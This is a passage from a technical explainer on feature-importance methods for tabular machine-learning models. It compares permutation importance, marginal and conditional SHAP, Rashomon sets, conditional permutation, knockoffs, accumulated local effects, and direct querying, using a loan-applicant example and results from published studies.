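A forest behaves differently and can give an irrelevant feature a positive score. In a smaller experiment, the label is *x*<sub>1</sub> plus noise, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with *x*<sub>1</sub>. Plotted, the rows lie along the diagonal. Shuffling *x*<sub>2</sub> moves many of them into the empty corners, for example to *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.9. A tree predicts the average label of the training rows in the same leaf, and those rows all lie along the diagonal. For the example row, a tree that reached the leaf by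 splitting on *x*<sub>1</sub> predicts about 0.1, which is correct, while one that split on *x*<sub>2</sub> predicts about 0.9. Along the diagonal, splits on either feature separate the rows in much the same way, so the forest contains splits on both. Shuffling *x*<sub>2</sub> therefore changes the forest's output, which gives *x*<sub>2</sub> a positive score.

This score is calculated correctly, since the forest does respond to *x*<sub>2</sub> in the corners. But the corners contain no real rows, so the score is a poor guide to what the forest does with real data and a worse guide to what determines the label.

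Neural networks give unstable predictions away from the diagonal. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on similar data and found that their predictions varied much more there than along the diagonal. However, the evidence that networks overrate correlated features is weaker than the evidence that forests do. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software. Their forests overrated *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, but their networks did not. The networks explained 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forests, so they had probably learned something close to the true linear rule.

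Linear regression is not always safe either. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one with products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data, a table of 506 districts with prices in thousands of dollars. The model explained about 92% of the variance in the test data, but shuffling the column for land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220. Predicting the average price everywhere would give an error of only 84. For one district with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, the property tax rate received a SHAP value of 448, and one of the altered rows used to calculate that value had a predicted price of −1,000. A random forest on the same data was much less affected. Forests average the labels they were trained on, so they can't predict a price outside the range of those labels.

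These scores rely on unrealistic rows, so a model's owner can also make the scores look harmless by changing the model's outputs on those rows without changing its decisions on real data.

### The case of a perfect copy

Suppose two columns are identical, perhaps because the bank recorded income twice. Both have mean 0, and both equal 2 in the row we want to explain. The label always equals *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the model is *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>. The model predicts 2 for this row and 0 on average, so there is a gap of 2 to divide between the columns.

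With the marginal value function, knowing only *x*<sub>1</sub> gives a prediction of 2. Knowing only *x*<sub>2</sub> gives 0, because the model ignores *x*<sub>2</sub> and the procedure fills in *x*<sub>1</sub> from unrelated rows. The SHAP values are therefore 2 and 0. With the conditional value function, knowing only *x*<sub>2</sub> also gives 2, because *x*<sub>1</sub> must then be 2 as well. Whichever feature comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a SHAP value of 1. LOCO gives zero for both, since a model refitted without one copy can use the other.

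Other models make exactly the same predictions on every row that can occur:

| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − 9*x*<sub>2</sub> | 20, −18 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Of the three scores, only marginal SHAP values distinguish the three models. This is a strength only if the differences between the models matter to the person asking.

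### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They use a similar example with two identical yes-or-no features, where conditional SHAP gives a nonzero score to a feature, *x*<sub>2</sub>, that the model doesn't use. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns the value function *v*, and the conditional *v* changes when *x*<sub>2</sub> becomes known, even though *f* doesn't depend on it.

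Their main argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how those features affect one another in real borrowers. To find the effect of one input, an investigator should therefore set it to a value and leave the other inputs unchanged. An applicant's actual savings are tied to her income, but a clerk could type any number into the program's savings field, whatever her income. Setting the known inputs in this way and averaging the resulting outputs gives exactly the marginal value function. Many papers therefore call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational.

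In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland say that *v*(*S*) should resemble the model's prediction for this row when only the features in *S* are known. Someone who knows the applicant is 29 also knows she hasn't been in her job for 35 years. Under squared error, the best estimate of the prediction is its average over people who share the known features. This average is the conditional value function. Aas and her coauthors regard the marginal version as an approximation that can be very inaccurate when features are dependent.

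They tested this on simulated data with ten correlated features. The average error of the SHAP values was 1.182 for the usual marginal calculation, 1.181 for TreeSHAP, and 0.199 for the best of their own estimates. But they measured error against the true conditional SHAP values, so the experiment shows that conditional values can be estimated fairly well, not that they are the right values to use.

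The choice between conditional and marginal methods can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues fitted boosted trees to bank transaction data to predict mortgage default, and grouped the 28 features by correlation. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional method and lowered it the most under the marginal method. A bank that had to give this customer a reason could truthfully report either result.

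Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is better in general. Their first example is a logistic regression that predicts default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set them to the average one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression the marginal SHAP value on the log-odds scale is exactly how much the output drops when the feature moves to its average. Still, an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model would do with different inputs needs that number, and conditional SHAP may point her to a feature the model doesn't use.

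In their second example, Chen and colleagues used a model only as a means of finding which genes affect a drug response. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated the response by adding together the activity of 40 of the genes and some noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a kind of regression that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. This is useful to a biologist choosing what to test next. However, they got similar results by using marginal SHAP with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

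Conditional SHAP can also give a score to a column that the developers left out. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality without using body mass index, but it still received credit because it is correlated with features such as waist circumference. An auditor could use this method on a bank's model that excludes ethnicity but uses postcodes. A score for ethnicity would be a reason to look further, but not evidence of how the model works, since all three models in the table above have the same conditional values. Chen and colleagues say that a simple correlation analysis can find such stand-ins too.

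A third position is that the answer depends on why the features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) works through a linear model with two features. If a hidden common cause links them, its causal version of SHAP equals the marginal one. If each feature influences the other, it equals the conditional one. If only one feature influences the other, it matches neither. The causal version is appealing for advice to borrowers, because staying in a job may raise a person's income, while a higher income doesn't add years in the job. But using it requires knowing why the features are correlated, and banks rarely know this.

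*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between marginal and conditional values a source of controversy. Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specified, because marginal values describe the program and conditional values describe what each column reveals about the program's output. A practical problem remains because marginal values may depend largely on rows on which nobody will ever use the program.

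### When equally good models disagree

The three models in the table have identical accuracy but different coefficients. Real columns are rarely perfect copies, but strong correlation has a similar effect because a model can get the shared information from either column and lose little accuracy.

Zhu and Apley (2025) give an example in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. They generated 200 rows in which two features had nearly identical values and mattered about equally, fitted a neural network, and repeated this with 100 fresh datasets. The networks all predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their SHAP scores for the two features averaged 0.30 and 0.33, but in the most extreme case they were 0.689 and 0.005. Anyone who had seen only that network's scores would have concluded that the second feature was useless.

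Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance as a response. An analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear regressions on the table, and finds the lowest error any of them achieves. All models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of this minimum form the Rashomon set. The analyst then reports the feature's lowest and highest permutation importance across the set, instead of its importance in a single model.

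In the copy example, every model *wx*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*)*x*<sub>2</sub> with *w* between 0 and 1 predicts perfectly. If the features have a variance of 1, the permutation importance of *x*<sub>1</sub> is 2*w*², which ranges from 0 to 2 across these models, and *x*<sub>2</sub> has the same range. The low end shows that a good model can ignore the feature, and the high end shows that another can depend on it heavily. LOCO gives both features a score of 0, so it shows only the low end. If a feature's range starts well above zero, every good model in the class depends on that feature.

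The range depends on the class of models. If *w* can take any value, the range has no upper limit. For example, 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − 9*x*<sub>2</sub> scores 200. If the copies are imperfect, the error tolerance sets a limit, but it may be a loose one, because models can be accurate on the real rows and still behave very differently between them. The analyst also has to search the class for the extremes, which is much harder than scoring one model. And since the range describes what good models could do, the applicant can't use it to learn which column the bank's own model used.

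### Repairs and what they cost

The oldest repair is conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among rows that are similar in the other features. The applicant would exchange her years in the job with other people of about her age. This keeps the rows realistic, but it changes what the score measures. Zhu and Apley show that in a linear model, a feature with coefficient β and variance 1 that has a correlation ρ with one other feature scores

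$$2\beta^{2}(1-\rho^{2}).$$

A feature with coefficient 1 scores 0.38 when its correlation with another feature is 0.9. An independent feature with coefficient 0.5 scores 0.5 and so ranks higher, even though the same change in it moves the model's output only half as much. A feature that is a perfect copy of another scores zero, as with LOCO.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should discount information that a feature shares with others. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that a score should be zero exactly when a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features already provide. For example, a house's floor area and number of rooms overlap, so an analyst who wants to know what each adds to the other should discount both. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that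 someone who only wants useful predictors may prefer no discount. Their framework also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing duplicates first. Zhu and Apley worry as much about underrating important features as about extrapolation. The discount makes sense for a bank deciding which data to stop buying, but it is dangerous in an audit, because a bank could make an objectionable column look unimportant by adding another column that resembles it.

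Conditional permutation is also slow. Foote and Krizanc (*TRIP*, 2025) describe it as effective for tables of up to about 500 rows and impractical for much larger ones. When there are many features, few rows have similar values for all the features that aren't being permuted, so the groups used for permutation have to be broad and some extrapolation returns.

Refitting the model avoids unrealistic rows. Hooker and Mentch compared conditional permutation with LOCO and with two methods that refit the model after scrambling a feature. All of them ranked the ten features in the same order, apart from random variation, for forests, networks and linear models. Refitting takes extra computation, except with tabular foundation models, which don't need it. All of these methods also lower the scores of *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or scrambling both correlated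 features and then refitting to find out what they contribute together.

Analysts can also add up SHAP values over a group of correlated features. In the copy example, the total is 2 for all three models and both value functions. Aas and colleagues recommend such groups for readability, but grouping doesn't always remove contradictions. The contradictory results for their mortgage customer were already group totals, and the groups were presumably still correlated with one another.

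Knockoffs are artificial features that have the same correlations with the rest of the table as the originals but carry no extra information about the label. Replacing a column with its knockoff therefore preserves correlations that shuffling would break. The drawback of both knockoffs and conditional permutation is that they require a model of how the features depend on one another.

Borgonovo and colleagues try to make this easier by transforming the data first. They replace each value in a column with the value that has the same rank in a normal distribution. They then predict the transformed column from the other columns and shuffle the prediction errors among the rows. They add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. Every new value lies within the range of the real ones. If the transformed features are jointly normal (a Gaussian copula),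 the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. They apply the same transformation to knockoffs.

In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional score of *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Both new methods came close to the correct scores for the linear regression and the neural network, but were more erratic for the random forest. These data were generated with a Gaussian copula, so they meet the methods' assumption exactly. On the Boston data, which are a harder test, the zoning column's score fell from about 220 to 0.72 with the new conditional permutation, but only to 54 with the new knockoffs. A score of 54 is still large for prices whose total variance is 84, so the knockoff version had probably not removed the extrapolation. A fall in the score doesn't by itself prove that extrapolation was the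 cause, because conditional scores are lower for correlated features even when a model is perfect.

Accumulated local effects avoid large changes to a feature's value and don't lower its score for being correlated with other features. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals. For each row, the analyst moves the feature from the lower end of its interval to the upper end, keeps the other features fixed, and records the change in the prediction. The 29-year-old's one year in the job might become two, but never 35. Adding up the changes from interval to interval gives a curve, and the variance of the curve measures the feature's importance. Zhu and Apley extend this to interactions by linking the steps of similar rows into many separate curves. In a linear model, a feature with variance 1 and coefficient β scores β², whatever its correlation with other features.

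They compared this with marginal SHAP on 10,000 rows with four features, one of them irrelevant. Features *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> had a correlation of 0.9. Because *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> interact, they should score about the same, and *x*<sub>3</sub> should score lower. All three models explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation.

| Model | SHAP score: *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> | Local-effects score: *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> |
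|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.31, 1.34, 1.13 | 1.63, 1.63, 1.14 |
| Boosted trees | 1.30, 1.20, 1.23 | 1.65, 1.56, 1.17 |
| Random forest | 1.28, 1.05, 1.37 | 1.69, 1.65, 1.24 |

SHAP ranks *x*<sub>3</sub> as the least important feature for the network and the most important for the forest, but local effects rank it last for all three models. The models therefore seem to treat real rows similarly, and most of the disagreement in the SHAP scores probably comes from regions without data. When Zhu and Apley tested the models outside the range of the data, the boosted trees and especially the forest did much worse than the network.

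The method needs only two predictions per row for each feature, and no new models. It works poorly when correlation is extreme, because even a short step in one column makes two identical columns differ. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are identical and have a variance of 1, their scores in the model 10*x*<sub>1</sub> − 9*x*<sub>2</sub> would be 100 and 81, although the output on real rows has a variance of only 1. Borgonovo and colleagues tried a simpler index that squares the separate steps without accumulating them, but its values depended on how finely they divided the feature's range.

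An analyst may not need any of these repairs if the shuffled rows are realistic enough. Foote and Krizanc designed the TRIP test to check this for random forests. They add a column of random numbers to the table before fitting the forest. They then shuffle a feature and measure how far each altered row is from the training rows that share its leaves. They do the same for the random column, which is independent of everything else, and compare the distances. If the distances are clearly larger for the real feature, the forest is extrapolating. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the forest were not extrapolating.

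In simulated tables of 500 rows, features with correlations of 0.75 had p-values around 0.0001, and ordinary permutation importance overrated them considerably. At a correlation of 0.25, the middle half of the p-values ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.75, and the scores were only slightly inflated. The test also flagged two uncorrelated features, the sine and cosine of a random angle. Points with these coordinates lie on a circle, and shuffling one coordinate moves them off it. An analyst who checked only the correlations would have missed this problem.

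TRIP becomes unreliable with many features, because distances between rows become more alike as columns are added. Foote and Krizanc tried it on tables with 50 to 150 rows and 10 to 250 features, and the p-values of dependent features rose with the number of features under every distance measure they used. To address this, they combine correlated columns into a few new ones before fitting the forest. The importance scores then describe the combinations, so an auditor would have to search within them for a single objectionable column.

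## Does a SHAP value show how the model responds to a feature?

SHAP values can mislead even if the features are independent and the bank has calculated every value exactly. The applicant's SHAP values might show that her low balance added to her predicted risk, but this doesn't mean that a higher balance would reduce it. Changing her balance might make no difference to the prediction, while changing a feature with a SHAP value of zero might make a large one.

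### A tree with two features

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a regression tree with two features, each of which is 0 or 1. If *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the output is 1 regardless of *x*<sub>2</sub>. If *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0, the output is −1/2 when *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 and 3/2 when *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The four possible rows are equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional value functions agree.

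Take the row where both features are 1 and the prediction is 1. The value function averages the outputs of all rows that match the known features:

| Known features | Outputs of matching rows | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1, 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If *x*<sub>1</sub> becomes known first, *v* rises from 3/4 to 1, so *x*<sub>1</sub> adds 1/4. If it becomes known second, *v* falls from 5/4 to 1, so it adds −1/4. The SHAP value of *x*<sub>1</sub> is the average of these two changes, which is 0. *x*<sub>2</sub> adds 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1/4. The two SHAP values add up to 1/4, the gap between the prediction of 1 and the average of 3/4, as they should.

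But changing *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0 in this row leaves the output at 1, while changing *x*<sub>1</sub> to 0 raises it to 3/2. So *x*<sub>1</sub> has a SHAP value of zero even though changing it changes the prediction, and all the credit goes to *x*<sub>2</sub>, which can't change the prediction on its own.

The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the outputs −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α for any nonzero α; the tree above has α = 1/4. For every such α, *x*<sub>1</sub> has a SHAP value of 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> has a SHAP value of α. With α = 100, changing *x*<sub>1</sub> would move the output from 1 to 201, even though its SHAP value is 0.

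The same problem occurs in models without the sudden jumps of a tree's output. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same researchers, gives examples that are Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit on how steeply their output can change. In one of these models, both features range from 0 to 2, and the SHAP values at (1, 1) are again 0 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 1/4 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. Yet as long as *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1, the output is 1 for every value of *x*<sub>2</sub>, while a small increase in *x*<sub>1</sub> raises the output by twice that amount.

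### Replacing the value function

In the tree, the SHAP value of *x*<sub>2</sub> comes entirely from the case where *x*<sub>1</sub> is unknown. Once *x*<sub>1</sub> is known to be 1, the output can't change, so *x*<sub>2</sub> adds nothing. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes the general point that SHAP values differ from zero only because of sets of known features that don't determine the prediction. For those sets, the value function averages over rows that may be very different from the applicant's. Here the outputs −1/2 and 3/2 both belong to rows with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0. Someone could set the SHAP values by choosing those two outputs, and *x*<sub>2</sub> would still have no effect on the output when *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1.

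*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) therefore blames the value function and not the Shapley rule, which only averages the changes it receives. Létoffé and colleagues keep the rule and use a value function that asks whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction. A set *S* is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values keeps the output nearly the same, whatever values the other features take:

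$$\text{for every row } x' \text{ with } x'_S = x_S:\quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta .$$

The user chooses δ, the largest change that counts as negligible. A yes-or-no decision must stay the same. The new value function is 1 if *S* is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the tree, *x*<sub>1</sub> is sufficient alone and *x*<sub>2</sub> is not, so *x*<sub>1</sub> gets a corrected score of 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> gets 0. The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

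A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set, which is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. This fixes the problem in the tree, but corrected scores still don't show how the model responds to a feature. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has a low balance or is new in their job, and both are true of the applicant. Each fact is sufficient for a refusal, so each feature scores 1/2, yet she would still be refused if she changed only one. The scores also don't show the direction or size of an effect. In the model 100*a* + *c*, with *a* and *c* independent and normally distributed, neither feature is sufficient alone because the other could take any value. Both score 1/2, although the output is a hundred times as sensitive to *a*.

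*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) criticises the sufficient-or-not test as too coarse. Two sets of features can both fail the test even though one rules out many more counterexamples, which are changed rows that receive a different prediction. In the paper's example with three features, no single change alters the prediction, but changing any pair can. Features 1 and 2 together give one counterexample, features 1 and 3 give four, and features 2 and 3 give two. Any two features are sufficient, so the corrected scores are 1/3 each. Huang and colleagues instead divide each pair's counterexamples between its features. Apart from a common factor, the finer scores are 2.5, 1.5 and 3, so feature 3 matters most. For decision trees, these scores can be calculated in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed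 power of the tree's size.

The original corrected scores are hard to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* reports that the new value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old ones, and Létoffé and colleagues know of no polynomial-time method for calculating the scores exactly. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling random orders of the features. It also checks sufficiency only on a sample of rows, because checking every possible row is impractical for complex models. For each set of features, it looks for a sampled row that matches the original on those features but has a different prediction. Each check takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of rows. A set can pass merely because the sample contains no counterexample.

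Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP program on ten tables and one set of images. They explained the predictions of logistic regression, decision tree, nearest-neighbour or boosted-tree models on 50 rows of each table, and gave both programs the same samples. nuSHAP took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds on average, and SHAP took from almost zero to 28 seconds. They measured agreement between the programs' top five features by rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the highest ranks. With SHAP values ranked by absolute size, the average overlap ranged from 0.08 for boosted trees on an insurance table to 0.84 for a decision tree on the four-feature iris table.

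They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, and find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1. It can't reach 1 with their settings, because stopping at five features limits it to 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.97. The limit is 0.94 for iris, which has only four features, so the two programs nearly agreed on that table, though they disagreed badly on several larger ones. The experiment also takes the corrected scores as the standard. It shows that the two definitions often lead to different rankings, but not that either ranking helps anyone predict what a model will do.

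### An impossibility theorem

The tree is a single invented example, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training rows. This is the efficiency axiom under another name. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP values meet both conditions. So does integrated gradients, for suitably smooth models. Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks that moves in a straight line from a baseline row to the row of interest and adds up the effect of each feature along the way.

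Suppose the applicant wants to know whether her predicted risk would rise or fall with her balance, within €100 of its present value. She sees the scores and nothing else, and may use any rule she likes to decide between the two answers, including tossing a coin. Let *h* be the probability that she answers "fall" after seeing the scores Φ(*f*) for the model *f*. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "rise" for the rising model that is hardest for her rule, and her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers "fall" for the hardest falling model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

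$$\underbrace{\inf_{f \text{ rising}} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big]}_{\text{specificity}} \;\le\; 1 - \underbrace{\inf_{f \text{ falling}} h(\Phi(f))}_{\text{sensitivity}} .$$

Flipping a fair coin gives 0.5 on both, and always answering "rise" gives 1 on one and 0 on the other. Both totals are 1, and no rule that uses the scores can give a higher total. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as the output changing with the balance or staying flat.

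The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be continuous around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the local range. One past borrower with a balance outside her €100 range is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this, but linear models don't.

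The proof constructs two models that have the same scores but respond in opposite ways near the row. For example, with one feature *x* spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first model could equal *x* up to 0.2 and then fall by 1 per unit, while the second equals −*x* up to 0.2 and then falls by 3 per unit. The row to explain is *x* = 0, where both models predict 0. Both predictions average −0.32. With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the prediction minus the average, so the feature scores 0.32 in both models, even though the first rises at 0 and the second falls. Changing the slope beyond 0.2 can give the feature any score in either model. With more features, linearity reduces the problem to this case.

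The scores depend on distant rows, which the applicant's question isn't about. A plain gradient, the slope of the output at her row, doesn't depend on them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on the model, so the gradient may still be useless for a change of €1,000.

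### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data, using five tables and three sets of images. The tables covered wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age. For each dataset, they trained ten networks to similar accuracy from different random starting points, then explained each network's predictions on the same 20 test examples. To measure a network's true response to a feature, they made 20 copies of the example, shifted the feature in each copy by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

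One task was recourse, which here means finding whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted "increase" whenever the feature's score was above a threshold. The other task was detecting spurious features, which the model should ignore but may not. For this, they used the absolute score to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted how often the method was right against how often it raised a false alarm.

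| Method | Results on the five tables |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Near random guessing in almost all tests |
| Integrated gradients | Near random guessing in almost all tests, and dependent on the baseline row |
| Gradients | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others |
| LIME | Much better than guessing on some tasks, no better on others |

LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs at random points near the row. For images, every method was about as accurate as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a local slope to describe well how they respond to a feature.

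The recourse results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look, because the rule in the experiment would do badly even on a linear model. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average. A feature with a positive coefficient and a below-average value therefore gets a negative SHAP value, although increasing the feature would raise the output. Dividing the SHAP value by that difference gives the coefficient exactly. The experiment refutes the common belief that a positive SHAP value means "more of this raises the output". A cleverer way of interpreting SHAP values might have done better on these particular networks, although the theorem rules out one that works for all networks.

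Detecting spurious features doesn't depend on the sign, so the poor results on that task are harder to dismiss. They may partly be because a value close to the average gets a small score even if the model is very sensitive to the feature. These 2022 experiments used small networks and didn't test tree ensembles or tabular foundation models.

### Are real models simple enough?

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the inequality would hold even if a rule failed on one strange model and worked on nearly all others. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a calculation for a very simple class of models, *ax*<sup>*n*</sup> − *x*, where *a* comes from a standard normal distribution. Take *n* = 2 and a baseline with mean 0 and variance 0.75. At *x* = 1, the slope is 2*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* is above 0.5. The score is 0.25*a* − 1, which is positive only when *a* is above 4. The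 signs therefore disagree when *a* is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Failures needn't be rare, but this rate depends on an artificial choice of models. The experiments are better evidence that the problem affects ordinary networks.

Real model classes might also be narrower than the theorem assumes. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues investigate how narrow a class has to be for an explanation to be informative. They imagine a user who knows the model's class and its prediction for one row. Many models fit these facts, and a SHAP explanation rules some of them out. The explanation is informative if this sometimes reduces the number of possible patterns of predictions on a random sample of other rows.

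If features are continuous and any combination of them can occur, SHAP values are completely uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A row's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at rows that share at least one exact value with that row. A deep enough tree can therefore predict anything at each sampled row, by putting a tiny leaf around it that avoids all the points that affect the SHAP values. This remains true however many rows are explained, as long as the number is finite. It also holds for additive models built from such trees, where each SHAP value exactly recovers the feature's own contribution, because a feature's contribution at one value doesn't constrain its contribution at the next.

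SHAP values do become informative if the trees have a maximum depth *K*, because such a tree has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> different outputs. This limit is restrictive for a single shallow tree, but an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10 is equivalent to one tree with a depth of up to 10,000. The result still applies to the ensemble, although the argument for it requires a sample of around 2<sup>10,000</sup> rows. Even then, "informative" means only that the explanation excludes something.

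Günther and colleagues, however, demand certainty. They treat a pattern of predictions as still possible if even one model in the class produces it, even if training is very unlikely to produce that model. A user willing to discount such unlikely models could learn more, but Günther and colleagues leave this case to future work. They accept SHAP as a rough guide for exploring data or debugging code. For an applicant who needs a reliable answer, they recommend adding information about how simple or stable the model is. This is easy for a bank that uses logistic regression, but not for one that uses a large ensemble.

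Another defence of SHAP values is that they are meant to divide a prediction's departure from the average among the features, not to show the response to a change. They do divide it correctly in the tree. Rows with *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 have an average output of 5/4, compared with 3/4 for all rows, so *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 is associated with higher outputs. This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but many people use the values to judge what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Liu and others, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. That is a claim about what would happen if the rule changed. The applicant is interested in her balance for a similar reason, since she already knows that her predicted risk is high and wants to know how to lower it.

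### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model to answer it. If the applicant wants to know how another €1,000 in her account would change the prediction, the bank can change €150 to €1,150, keep her other features the same, and read off the new probability. In the two-feature tree, changing each feature once, with the other held fixed, is enough to show that only *x*<sub>1</sub> matters on its own.

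Measuring the response directly can also take much less computation than SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues measured the true response to a feature with 20 altered copies of a row, which takes 20 runs of the network, or 200 for ten features. Their SHAP calculations for tables combined 100 background rows with 500 sampled subsets, which takes up to 50,000 runs for each row.

Finding out whether the output changes anywhere in a range takes more than one query. Let δ now be the width of the range, ε the smallest change worth detecting, and *L* a limit on how fast the output can change per unit of the feature. The analyst tries *n* random values in the range and concludes that the model responds to the feature if any output differs from the original. A model that ignores the feature never fails this test, so the specificity is 1. Bilodeau and colleagues give the sensitivity as

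$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With *L* = 1, a range of 5% and a change of 1%, five queries detect the response 92% of the time, assuming the largest change occurs well inside the range. If it occurs at the end, the 2 in the formula becomes 1, and it takes eleven queries to exceed 90%. An analyst can avoid these extra queries by also testing the end of the range.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity of 90%. If the largest change occurs only where all ten features are at the ends of their ranges, the same random search would need about 22 million queries.

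Direct queries can also produce unrealistic rows when features are correlated, for example if the bank raises the applicant's income and leaves her balance unchanged. They require a specific question, whereas SHAP values give an auditor a quick overview before she has one. She can test every feature separately, but she may miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

An analyst also needs to know what happens between the values she has tried. In a tree ensemble, when only one feature changes, the output can change only at that feature's split thresholds, which she can read from the trees. One query between each pair of neighbouring thresholds therefore gives the complete answer. A neural network has no such list of thresholds, and a useful limit on how fast its output can change is usually hard to find.

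## How can the inside of a tabular model be examined?

A tree ensemble computes its output using only tests on the table's columns, such as "current account below €200", and the numbers in its leaves, so there are no learned vectors to decode. A neural network's hidden representations are learned vectors, and their numbers aren't labelled with what they relate to, such as an applicant's balance or job. Researchers developed methods for interpreting these vectors on image and language networks before applying the methods to tables.

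The methods therefore can't help anyone who uses boosted trees. Many hospitals have good reason to keep conventional models, because Shaktah and colleagues found small differences in accuracy. A hospital could train a neural network to imitate its trees and then analyse that network, but the network might reach the same outputs by different steps.

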